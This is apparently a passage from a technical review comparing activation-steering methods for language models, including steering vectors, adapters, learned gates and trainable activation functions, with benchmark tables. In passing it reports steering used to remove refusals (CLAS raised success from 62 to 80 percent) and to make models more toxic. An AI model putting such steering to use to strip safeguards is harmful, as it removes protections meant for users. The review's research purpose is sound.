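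The table may be unfair to computed vectors, because their quality depends heavily on which activations are averaged. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models towards 20 targets, including particular subjects, an emoji-heavy style and refusal, and counted an answer as a success if it was readable and showed the target. For each choice of activations, they kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths. The average success rate was 48 percent with activations from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, and 20 percent with activations averaged over all the tokens of answers that showed it.

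Ye and colleagues conclude that a good source for a steering vector is the moment when the model is about to produce the behaviour. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the standard computed vector on AxBench averages over answer tokens, which is close to the weakest source Ye and colleagues tried. A better source might therefore close some of the gap between computed and trained vectors, but they did not compare their vectors with trained ones.

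### Better training for a constant vector

A trained vector still needs a strength. With the strength fixed at 1 during training, vectors scored only 0.072 and 0.024 on the two Gemma models. The usual remedy is to train at varying strengths and then search for each vector's best strength, which takes hundreds of sample answers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (ICML 2026) instead trains the strength α together with the direction v.

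Only the product αv affects the model, but splitting it in two changes how training proceeds. One step changes the product by

Δα · v + α · Δv + Δα · Δv

The analysis requires that none of these terms vanishes or explodes as the activation size n grows. The optimiser, Adam, rescales gradients, so the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate. The condition then holds if the product of the two learning rates stays constant as n grows and neither α nor v starts too large relative to its learning rate. In practice, the entries of v start at around 1/√n and α starts at β√n, where β is a constant found by trial. For Gemma-2-2B, √n is 48, so β = 8 gives a starting strength of 384. β has to be tuned once for each model and layer, not for each vector.

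The second change is to add the vector to only a few prompt tokens, typically the first two and the last two. The vector is not added to the answer tokens, but the altered prompt tokens still affect them through attention. The rows below for trained vectors all use a preference loss like that of RePS. The Qwen results cover 100 concepts, and the other results cover 500.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
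|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Vector at all tokens, strength chosen afterwards | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Vector at all tokens, strength trained too | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Vector at a few prompt tokens, strength trained too | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Training the steering strength hardly changes the scores here, so its main benefit is removing the need to search for a strength. It helped more with the ordinary loss, for example raising the score on Qwen from 0.798 to 0.919. Restricting the vector to the prompt improved the score on every model and scored higher than prompting on two of the three. These are still constant vectors with a few thousand numbers each.

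The vector also damaged arithmetic much less when it was restricted to the prompt. On a small set of school mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B answered 93 percent correctly without steering, 89 percent when a prompt asked for the concept, 67 percent with the prompt-only vector and 4 percent with the vector at all tokens. The prompts for these problems were about 1,000 tokens long, and at that length the four altered tokens had less influence on the smaller models. On Gemma-2-2B, the prompt-only vector had a steering score of 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the vector at all tokens. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector scored higher, at 1.08 compared with 0.90.

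Other evidence also suggests that simple shifts can work almost as well as changing the weights. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, a trained "shift adapter" scored 0.867 on AxBench's 500 concepts and a rank-8 LoRA update scored 0.914. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval 0.021 to 0.072).

### What a function adds on ordinary tasks

AxBench measures whether a model mentions a concept. Adila and colleagues tested whether modules can match full fine-tuning on tasks with correct answers: three sets of commonsense and science questions, two sets of mathematics problems, and ListOps. In ListOps, the model must evaluate long nested expressions, such as the maximum of several lists of digits. For each task, they compared training a single vector, a rank-1 adapter or a rank-8 adapter after every block. On Llama-3.2-1B, the vectors have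 32,768 parameters in total and the rank-8 adapters have 524,288.

Each cell below gives the gap to full fine-tuning in percentage points, first averaged over the six tasks and then for ListOps alone.

| Model | Single vector | Rank 1 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.6 / −1.6 | −2.8 / −1.8 | −0.2 / −0.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −4.7 / −3.9 | −1.5 / −0.6 | −0.7 / −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.4 / −11.8 | −2.4 / −13.5 | −0.9 / −3.1 |
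| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 / −2.8 | −0.9 / +1.3 | within 0.9 / +1.9 |

(The −2.8 for Llama-3.1-8B is probably a misprint. The reported accuracies, 66.4 percent for the vector and 67.2 percent for full fine-tuning, give −0.8, which would make the average −1.4.)

A constant vector at each layer came within about 2 to 5 points of full fine-tuning. The learned map helped most on particular tasks. On Qwen3-4B, most of the vector's shortfall came from ListOps. Without ListOps, the average gap to full fine-tuning is 1.7 points for the vector, 0.2 for the rank-1 map and 0.5 for the rank-8 map. On the other three models, the gap on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 3.6 to 5.4 points with the vector and 0.6 to 1.8 with the rank-8 map.

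The rank-1 map was not always better than the fixed vector. It can vary the strength of the shift, but it has no constant term and still has only one direction at each layer. For Qwen on ListOps, using eight directions helped, but varying the strength of a single direction did not.

The details of a low-rank map can matter as much as its rank. ReFT at rank 8 and at every layer had average gaps of 2.8 to 10.9 points, even though it had as many parameters as the rank-8 adapter. Unlike the adapter, ReFT constrains the directions, but the two also differ in other ways, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate the effect of where a module acts from the effect of its form. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow general instructions, the difference between the two disappeared. Judges preferred each method's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's in 11.0 percent of comparisons,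 compared with 11.5 percent for full fine-tuning.

The nonlinear adapters did little better than the linear ones. In the instruction test, the nonlinear adapter won 11.3 percent of comparisons and the linear one 11.0, with standard errors of about half a point. When Adila and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the nonlinear adapter reached 84.7 percent and the linear one 84.3. They also compared the adapters at several ranks on Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, using four Qwen3 models. In the models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the two performed about equally well at every rank. In the 0.6-billion model, higher ranks gave worse and more variable results, possibly because of the extra capacity. Each adapter learned only one task, for which a linear map may be enough, so these results do not show whether a single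 linear map could serve thousands of behaviours.

### One map for thousands of concepts

HyperSteer tests input dependence fairly directly, because Sun and colleagues built versions with different inputs. The simplest version takes only a description of the concept, so each concept always gets the same vector. The best version also uses the steered model's activations on the current prompt. They trained both on about 16,000 concepts, with 72 prompts per concept, using the ordinary loss on example answers. "New concepts" are those that did not appear in training.

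| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

Access to the prompt's activations raised the score by 0.23 to 0.34. Some of this gain may come from the additional attention layers, which also make the network larger, but it is much bigger than any gain from nonlinearity in Adila and colleagues' experiments. HyperSteer matched prompting on the concepts it had trained on but was clearly behind on new ones. Its score on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training concepts, so further gains would require many more of them.

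FLAS beat prompting in all four columns. Jin and colleagues used 16,000 concepts too, and they varied the strength τ at random during training so that users could adjust it later. In the test, they kept it at 2 for every concept. The lead on the 9B model's new concepts is only 0.022. AxBench's list of held-out concepts is not public, so Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on 100 concepts they chose themselves and took the prompting score from earlier work. A difference this small could easily come from the choice of concepts. The lead of 0.253 on the 2B model is much harder to explain this way.

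FLAS was retrained with different parts removed to find out which ones mattered. The full version, which takes three steps, scored 1.015 on new concepts. The score fell to 0.970 with two steps and 0.837 with one, and ten steps were no better than three. It was 0.969 without attention to the other tokens, and 0.932 without the loss penalty that discourages similar shifts for different concepts.

Jin and colleagues take the bent paths as evidence that effective steering requires curved shifts that vary between tokens. Their results show that this module works better with several steps, but not that every effective method needs such shifts, since constant vectors at four prompt tokens outperformed prompting on two models.

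*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a flow, but trains it on stored activations without passing gradients through the language model. The flow learns to turn random noise into activations that fit a description. In training, it receives a mixture (1 − t) · noise + t · activation and predicts the difference between the activation and the noise. To steer, the method runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the desired behaviour. Going further back gives a stronger edit.

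For each language model, one such module handled personality traits, truthfulness, concepts and formatting rules. On ten AxBench concepts it scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.56 and 0.60 for LoReFT, which was trained separately for each concept. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoReFT scored higher, with 0.42 against 0.36. Combining behaviours in one description brought only small gains. With ten formatting rules, Qwen2.5-7B met 13.1 percent of them, compared with 10.4 percent without steering. Shi and colleagues did not test long answers, conversations with several turns or complex reasoning.

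### The price of a richer map

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison of 23 methods on the Gemma models, is less favourable to the large modules. It used 144 training examples for each of 500 concepts. The table gives the improvement in AxBench score over the unsteered model on 50 concepts. The last two columns show how much of that improvement remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

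| Method | Gain, 2B | Gain, 9B | Kept in other languages, 2B | Kept in other languages, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.84 | 1.03 | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 | 92% | 94% |
| Difference of means | 0.22 | 0.35 | 46% | 88% |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.88 | 57% | 76% |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.92 | 79% | 80% |
| HyperSteer | 0.58 | 0.91 | 57% | 76% |
| FLAS | 0.62 | 0.85 | 43% | 70% |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 1.18 | 92% | 96% |

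Full fine-tuning gained 0.73 and 0.59, but on only 13 and 15 concepts. FLAS fell well short of prompting here, unlike in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The amount of training data probably explains part of the difference. FLAS needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts to overtake prompting in Jin and colleagues' experiments, and Yang and colleagues trained it on 500. Yang and colleagues' prompts, which a newer language model wrote, may also have been better.

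The best method in the table, A-PSR from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), learns only one direction per layer, with a strength that depends on each token's activation. Prompting still did better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions, because a single direction could not represent what the instructions required. Yang and colleagues also measured declines in knowledge, reasoning and safety, and found that no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing larger declines.

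FLAS also shows signs of overfitting to its training text. When the language changed, the concept still appeared with most methods, but the answers became less relevant or less fluent. With FLAS on Gemma-2-2B, the gain in the concept rating fell from 1.06 to 0.47. On the larger model, it fell only from 1.15 to 1.01.

Larger modules do not always need more data. With only 24 examples per concept on Gemma-2-9B, HyperSteer still gained 0.71, while LoReFT gained 0.59, FLAS 0.17 and LoRA 0.09. HyperSteer starts from a pretrained language model and shares what it learns across concepts, which may be why it works with few examples of each. When the goal is to control a single behaviour, there are no other concepts to learn from, so a constant vector or a small adapter is more practical.

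Richer maps are also harder to inspect. A constant vector has one direction, which researchers can compare with other known directions, and its length limits how far it can move any activation. FLAS has no single direction to examine. Jin and colleagues found that the shifts it made at different tokens had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would mean the same direction. Even a linear adapter has no fixed limit on how far it can move an activation. The rank-1 map in the example moves the rude sentence at (0, 2) by about 2.5 units, but it would move an activation at (0, 20) by about 25, a shift that tests on inputs like the training data would not reveal.

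## Gates and nonlinearities: learning when and how strongly to steer

A gate sets how strongly a map acts on each token. Researchers have built gates from classifiers, from thresholds and from linear functions trained by gradient descent. All the gates described here work on a network with frozen base weights.

### A classifier as a gate

The basic gate in DSAS is a logistic classifier, one per layer, that separates source sentences from control sentences. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fit it "offline", meaning before any steering takes place. They run 32 source and 32 control sentences through the unsteered network and average the token activations within each sentence. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these 64 averages vary most, and they keep five of them. Finally, they fit the classifier to the five remaining numbers, with label 1 for source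 and 0 for control. The gate's value for an activation a is

h(a) = σ(w · Uᵀ(a − μ) + c)

where μ is the mean of the 64 averages, the columns of U are the PCA directions, w and c are the classifier's weights and constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid. Although the training data are sentence averages, the gate acts on each token separately when the model runs.

Suppose activations have two coordinates and PCA keeps one direction, (0.6, 0.8), with μ = (1, 1), w = 2 and c = −1. The token "idiot" has activation (2, 3). Subtracting μ gives (1, 2), the position along the PCA direction is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and the classifier's score is 2 × 2.2 − 1 = 3.4. The gate value is σ(3.4) ≈ 0.97. If the map's full shift is (−1, −2), the gate multiplies it by 0.97, and the activation moves to about (1.03, 1.06). The token "the", with activation (1, 0.5), has a score of −1.8 and a gate value of about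 0.14, so the same shift moves its activation only to about (0.86, 0.22).

The next layer has its own gate, which was trained on unsteered activations but now receives steered ones. If the first layer has already moved a token away from the source group, the next gate usually has a lower value and adds less steering.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues included PCA because a classifier with thousands of inputs and 64 examples can separate the groups by chance. In their tests, accuracy was about the same without PCA, but PCA made fitting 40 to 57 times faster. After fitting, U and w combine into a single vector, so the gate requires one dot product per token and layer. On Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), generating text with the gate took 5 to 6 percent longer than with an ungated vector.

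In some layers, the classifier barely distinguishes source from control. For bananas and for images, the team switched steering off in layers where the classifier's accuracy was below 75 percent. Multiplying the gate by 2A − 1, where A is the accuracy, gave the same trade-off without a threshold and removes steering from layers where accuracy is at chance level.

The experiment on steering away from bananas includes sample continuations of a neutral prompt, a fairy-tale opening about an old man and his two sons. Without a gate, LinEAS continued with an ancient Chinese text, while CAA and ITI continued with computer code. With the gate, all three methods produced more of the story. On a source prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated models avoided bananas by writing about cheese, other fruit or file names. In these examples, the gate protected the neutral prompt well, but the map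 did not produce refusals like those in the target set.

### Learning the gate and the map together

The end-to-end version drops PCA and the labels and relies on the source and control losses instead. With z = θ · a + c as the gate's score, the steered activation is

a′ = (1 − λf(z)) · a + λf(z) · (ω ⊙ a + b)

where θ, c, ω and b are learned and λ is an overall strength that the user sets. Because the gate no longer has to predict a label, f need not produce a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried the sigmoid and the ReLU, which is max(0, z).

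A sigmoid's output lies strictly between 0 and 1. The harmless token "the" therefore still gets 14 percent of the map in the example, and such small changes can add up over many layers. A ReLU is exactly 0 for every negative score, so "the" would not move. But a ReLU has no upper limit, so a score of 3.4 would move "idiot" 3.4 times as far as the full map would. Training can shrink the weights so that typical source tokens get values near 1, but a rare token with a very high score could still move much too far.

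ReLU and sigmoid gates also train differently. When a ReLU gate is shut, its gradient is zero, so an example that wrongly gets no steering cannot train the gate to open. A sigmoid gate always passes on some gradient, though very little when its output is near 0 or 1. But a ReLU gate can output values above 1, which may help because maps trained on sentence averages move toxic tokens too little.

The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on TET, then MMLU accuracy. For each method, the team chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5 percent and lowering MMLU by at most 3 percent of its original value.

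| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 74.2 |
| LinEAS, no gate | 9.8 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 73.6 |
| LinEAS, offline gate | 4.0 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 73.8 |
| LinEAS, end-to-end, ReLU | 5.2 / 60.0 | 1.6 / 52.1 | 12.9 / 74.2 |
| LinEAS, end-to-end, sigmoid | 6.1 / 59.5 | 0.9 / 51.6 | 14.8 / 73.6 |

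Adding the offline gate reduced toxicity on every model and also helped other maps. With CAA, for example, it cut toxicity on Qwen 2.5 (7B) from 14.2 to 9.8 percent, which is lower than any version of LinEAS in the table.

The case for training the gate end-to-end is weaker. On Gemma, both end-to-end versions beat the offline gate, in this comparison and over the full range of strengths. On the smaller Qwen model, the offline gate had the lowest toxicity, but the ReLU version scored half a point higher on MMLU and had lower perplexity. Over the full range, the ReLU version was about as good as the offline gate, and the sigmoid version was no better than it.

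On Qwen 2.5 (7B), the sigmoid version had slightly lower toxicity than plain LinEAS but did not improve the overall trade-off. The ReLU version matched or slightly beat the offline gate at low strengths and got worse at high ones. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched only a small range of training settings, so neither function is clearly better in general.

### What the gate responds to

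A gate trained on 64 sentences might respond to something other than toxicity. To test this, the team applied the offline gate to 600 new comments that people had labelled. It classified between 76 and 80 percent correctly, depending on the model. The gate values were also well calibrated. About 80 percent of comments with values near 0.8 were toxic, and the average gap between gate value and actual frequency of toxicity was 2.5 to 4.9 percentage points. But this test used sentence averages, while steering uses the gate on single tokens, where calibration could be worse.

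The single-token test used 2,000 posts in which people had marked the toxic words. It compared toxic and harmless tokens within toxic posts, so detecting that a post was toxic was not enough. The toxic token had the higher gate value in 70 percent of comparisons on the two Qwen models and 76 percent on Gemma, against 50 percent by chance. The gate therefore tends to open more on toxic words, but it also opens on many harmless ones nearby. In image generation, the gate mostly limited blurring to pictures that contained the chosen object, but the blur usually spread beyond the object.

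Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tested uninformative training data by adding random noise to the training activations. As the noise increased, the results of CAA with the gate approached those of plain CAA at about half the strength, because the classifier could no longer separate the groups and its values stayed near 0.5 everywhere. They present this as evidence that the gate fails safely with uninformative labels, but they did not change the labels. Wrong labels could be more harmful, since swapping the source and control labels would make the gate open on neutral text and close on toxic text.

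*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) provides separate evidence for classifier gates, on a different behaviour. It tested steering meant to make three models abstain from answering factual questions that they were uncertain about and would otherwise get wrong. When gated and ungated steering were matched for side effects on another group of questions, gated steering raised abstention by 29 points on a LLaMA model, 25 on a Qwen model and 17 on a Gemma model, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points without the gate.

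### Thresholds in CAST and MERA

CAST, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes a single yes-or-no decision about whether to steer. It measures how closely an activation aligns with a stored direction and, if the similarity passes a threshold, steers the whole response at a fixed strength. For each model, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues searched for the best combination of a threshold and up to three layers. The resulting triggers had F1 scores of 70 to 73 percent (F1 combines the share of toxic inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that are toxic). Raising the steering strength does not help with toxic prompts that the trigger misses.

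MERA, by Hedström and colleagues (2025), also has a threshold but sets the strength from the activation. It looks for the smallest change v that brings a classifier's predicted probability down to a limit α:

minimise ‖v‖² subject to p(a + v) ≤ α

For a linear classifier with score s = w · a + c, the answer has a simple formula. If s₀ is the score at which the probability equals α, then

v = −(max(0, s − s₀) / ‖w‖²) · w

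In the earlier example, the score is 1.2a₁ + 1.6a₂ − 3.8, and α = 0.5 gives s₀ = 0. The token "idiot" has a score of 3.4, so v = −(3.4/4) · (1.2, 1.6) = (−1.02, −1.36), which lowers its score to exactly 0. The token "the" already has a score below 0, so MERA leaves it unchanged. MERA is therefore a ReLU gate along the classifier's direction, computed with a formula instead of trained end to end.

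This formula works only for shifts along that direction, so MERA cannot gate a map like the one in LinEAS. According to Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, it also assumes that the inputs to protect come from the target set, which fails when the target is a narrow behaviour such as refusal. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) credits MERA with better accuracy than CAA but notes that MERA was designed mainly for supervised tasks, not open-ended text.

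The next table shows how both methods did on the toxicity test, with the same perplexity and MMLU limits as before. ITI is the natural baseline for MERA because it also moves activations perpendicular to a classifier's boundary.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, no gate | 16.5 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 72.7 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 72.1 |
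| ITI with DSAS gate | 11.8 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 72.7 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 74.3 |
| CAA with DSAS gate | 8.6 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 73.0 |

MERA had lower toxicity than plain ITI on all three models, and on Gemma it traded off toxicity against MMLU about as well as ITI with the DSAS gate. CAST was much less consistent. On Gemma it rarely switched on, so toxicity stayed high and MMLU did not change. On Qwen 2.5 (7B), it had lower toxicity than every version of LinEAS and no loss on MMLU. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues point out that an MMLU answer is a single token, which suits a one-time decision about whether to steer, and that DSAS had the better trade-off when they measured perplexity on longer text.

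### Gates with no upper or lower limit

The gates so far are never negative. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, removed this limit in a method called CLAS, which uses the score itself as the strength:

a′ = a + (c · a + c₀) · d

This is the rank-1 adapter from the earlier comparison of maps, with an added constant and an output direction d fixed in advance. Hsu and colleagues take d from a classifier that separates prompts with a concept from prompts without it. Gradient descent then learns only the vector c and the number c₀ at each layer, from ten example answers per task. Training makes these answers more likely and uses no source loss or control loss.

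The scores from the example show how the choice of function changes the gate:

| Function of the score | "idiot", score 3.4 | "the", score −1.8 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | CAST, once per response |
| Sigmoid | 0.97 | 0.14 | DSAS |
| ReLU | 3.4 | 0 | End-to-end DSAS; MERA after rescaling |
| No function | 3.4 | −1.8 | CLAS |

In CLAS, a negative value pushes the token away from the concept, so the method can steer parts of one answer in opposite directions. A fixed strength can only push the whole answer one way. In one demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B filled in one field of a form in a positive tone and another in a negative tone, and copied a third exactly.

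Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks, including step-by-step mathematics, translation, refusal and the removal of refusals. They scored 50 new prompts per task. The table gives average accuracy in percent. For each model, every method uses the same directions, except in the two rows with random directions.

| Steering | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
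| Fixed strength | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| DSAS gate | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| CLAS | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Fixed strength, random direction | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |
| CLAS, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |

CLAS clearly beat a fixed strength on every model. Tuning it on Qwen took about three minutes, compared with an hour for a search over fixed strengths. The DSAS gate made little difference. With two other ways of finding the directions, it did slightly better than a fixed strength in some cases and slightly worse in others.

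Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. DSAS multiplies all its gates by one overall strength, although activations differ in size between layers. Its classifier also learns to recognise inputs, not to choose the strength that produces the best answer. DSAS also had little chance to help in this test, because every prompt called for steering and its gate is meant to leave other prompts alone.

The gain depended on the task. CLAS added 34 points on step-by-step mathematics but did about as well as a fixed strength on positive sentiment. On refusing toxic requests, a fixed strength reached 95.0 percent and CLAS 94.5. On removing refusals, CLAS raised the result from 62.0 to 80.3 percent. In these experiments, the learned gate was more useful for removing a safety behaviour than for strengthening one.

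Hsu and colleagues argue that CLAS remains interpretable because its directions are known and can also detect their concepts, with an average accuracy of 93 to 97 percent. This argument is weakened by the results on Qwen, where CLAS with a random direction did better than a fixed strength with the proper one. Much of the behaviour must therefore come from the learned vectors c, and knowing what d stands for is little help in predicting when c will turn it on.

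### Gates for several behaviours at once

Two steering vectors that work separately can fail together, because each changes the activations that the other one acts on. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, address this by training CLAS gates together. Each behaviour keeps its own fixed direction, computed as a difference of means, and the module adds up the changes:

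a′ = a + g₁(a) · d₁ + g₂(a) · d₂

When a gate for German is trained alone, it receives activations only from a model steered towards German. Turning on a gate for humour as well changes the activations the German gate receives. Gurgurov and colleagues therefore train the gates separately first, then continue training them with both switched on, using, for instance, funny answers in German. They call this joint training, although it changes only the gates.

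The experiments tested nine models on 126 pairs, each combining one of nine languages with one pole of a behaviour such as formality, truthfulness or refusal. The score combines success on the language, success on the behaviour and relevance to the question.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
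| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

Some of the advantage over fixed strengths may come from the training data. The joint gates learned from examples of each combination, while Gurgurov and colleagues tuned the fixed strengths for one behaviour at a time. But this difference cannot explain the gap of about four points between the last two rows, because both of those methods trained on combinations.

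The gates also preserved more knowledge. On two Llama models, average accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning tests was 70.7 percent without steering. It fell to 63.9 percent with two joint gates and to 41.6 percent with two fixed strengths.

With only the ordinary loss on example answers, gates could shrink towards zero, so Gurgurov and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between each gate value and the best fixed strength. Removing the penalty made results substantially worse. The penalty keeps the gates open, whereas the control loss in DSAS closes the gate on neutral inputs. Nothing in Gurgurov and colleagues' training specifically trains the gates to leave neutral text unchanged.

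Joint training also changed how the two gates combined. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of cases in which they had the same sign fell from 71 to 39 percent, while the average product of their sizes rose from 0.08 to 0.46. After joint training, one gate usually pushed towards its behaviour while the other pushed away from its own, so a single gate value no longer indicates how much of a behaviour the text needs.

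The behaviours included refusal, truthfulness, social bias and toxicity. Gurgurov and colleagues steered each one in both directions and counted making a model more toxic as a success, just as they did making it less toxic, so the average does not measure safety.

### What "learned activation function" can mean

The phrase is confusing because "activation function" normally means the simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that a network applies to each number after a linear step, not a function of the activation vector. This usage took time to settle. *A survey on modern trainable activation functions* (Apicella, Donnarumma and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1999 survey that used the term for the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs and called the nonlinearity the "output function".

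In work on steering, a "learned activation function" could mean a steering map, which is a learned function applied to activations. It could also mean the nonlinearity inside a gate, although in DSAS the researchers choose the sigmoid or ReLU and training adjusts only the score that goes into it. Or it could mean a nonlinearity in the network itself whose shape gradient descent adjusts. This last kind has no gate or target behaviour and acts on every input.

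*Curvature Tuning*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, calls its method "model steering", but it belongs to this last group. It replaces each ReLU in a network with a smoother function:

φ(x) = c · x · σ(βx / (1 − β)) + (1 − c) · (1 − β) · ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − β)))

As β approaches 1, φ approaches the ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Lower values of β smooth that corner. The first term lies below the ReLU and the second above it, so mixing them equally (c = 0.5) largely cancels the two shifts. With β and c both at 0.5, φ maps inputs of −1, 0 and 1 to about −0.10, 0.17 and 0.90, where a ReLU would give 0, 0 and 1.

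The title describes the method as training-free, which is true of its basic form, where the whole network shares one β, c stays at 0.5, and the user tries values of β without backpropagation. The later version of *Curvature Tuning* adds a trainable form, in which gradient descent learns a separate β and c for each output neuron. Both forms keep the network's original weights frozen but require training a new final classifier for each task.

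On 12 image datasets, a ResNet-50 with only a new classifier reached an average accuracy of 76.2 percent. Tuning a single β raised this to 76.9, rank-1 LoRA reached 78.7, and the trainable form reached 81.3. But on two image transformers, LoRA scored about 5 points higher than the trainable form.

The method's most striking result is a 1,033 percent improvement in ResNet-50's resistance to adversarial images. This figure is an average of relative gains on three datasets, and nearly all of it comes from ImageNet, where accuracy under attack rose from 0.3 to 9.3 percent. The value of β was also chosen on the benchmark used to measure the improvement.

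Bachmann (2026), in *dynActivation*, trains the nonlinearity together with all the network's weights. Each layer has two extra numbers, α and β, and uses

f(x) = (α − β) · g(x) + βx

where g is a standard function such as ReLU. If g is the ReLU, f is a line with slope α for positive inputs and slope β for negative ones. The same function can be written as α · ReLU(x) − β · ReLU(−x), which is a small network of two ordinary ReLU neurons. Apicella and colleagues show that this is common: many trainable activation functions are equivalent to extra layers with fixed nonlinearities and constraints on their weights.

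Bachmann's gains depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a network with attention scored 78.3 percent, up from 64.3 percent with the fixed version of the same function, while a ResNet-18 hardly changed. In a small language model, a variant of the method had lowered perplexity by 10 percent at training step 5,620, but the difference had disappeared by step 34,300.

Neither work tests a safety-relevant behaviour in a language model. *Curvature Tuning* covers image classification, including adversarial images, and Bachmann's language-model experiments measure perplexity. The available results on toxicity, refusal, truthfulness and abstention come from gates on frozen networks.

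## Training the steering module and the weights at the same time

Adila and colleagues decided to train a LoRA update and a low-rank adapter together after comparing how small changes to the weights and to the activations each affect a block's output.

### Which weight changes steering can imitate

The MLP in most current language models is a gated linear unit, which takes an activation h and computes

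GLU(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

W_g and W_u turn the activation into two longer vectors, φ is a nonlinear function, and W_d brings the product back to the activation's original size. (The "gate" in the name is part of the MLP and is unrelated to a steering gate.)

If a module adds a small Δh to the activation before the MLP, the output changes by approximately

W_d [(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

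If fine-tuning makes small changes to the three matrices instead, the output changes by approximately

W_d [(φ′(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(W_g h) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)] + ΔW_d m

The brackets have the same form, with W_g Δh in place of ΔW_g h and W_u Δh in place of ΔW_u h. Shifting the MLP's input can therefore imitate a change to W_g or W_u, as long as a single Δh fits both terms. The steering formula has no counterpart to the last term, ΔW_d m. For example, if the MLP's output has two coordinates and W_d writes only to the first, changing the MLP's input can't affect the second, but changing W_d can.

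A module placed after the MLP can supply this missing term because it changes the MLP's output directly. But fine-tuning also changes attention, whose output reaches the next block through both the skip connection and the MLP. A module placed after the whole block acts on the sum of both paths, which is why Adila and colleagues chose this position.

A module that acts on the sum cannot always separate the MLP's output from what the skip connection carries. Suppose the skip connection carries 0 for one input and 2 for another, and the MLP adds 1 and −1 respectively. The sum is 1 in both cases, so the module has to treat the two inputs alike. A module on the MLP's output could double that output, which would raise the first sum to 2 and lower the second to 0.

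Adila and colleagues derive how much a linear map on the sum loses compared with a linear map on the MLP's output:

relative error = Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) · sin² θᵢ

The intended change varies across inputs in several independent patterns, and σᵢ is the size of the i-th pattern. The angle θᵢ measures how far that pattern is from the patterns in the sum. The map reproduces the pattern exactly when the angle is zero and loses it completely when the angle is a right angle, as in the example. The error is small if inputs that are close together in the MLP's output are also close together in the sum.

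The comparison between steering and fine-tuning holds only for small changes. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for larger ones, and strong steering usually makes large changes.

### What the two can do together

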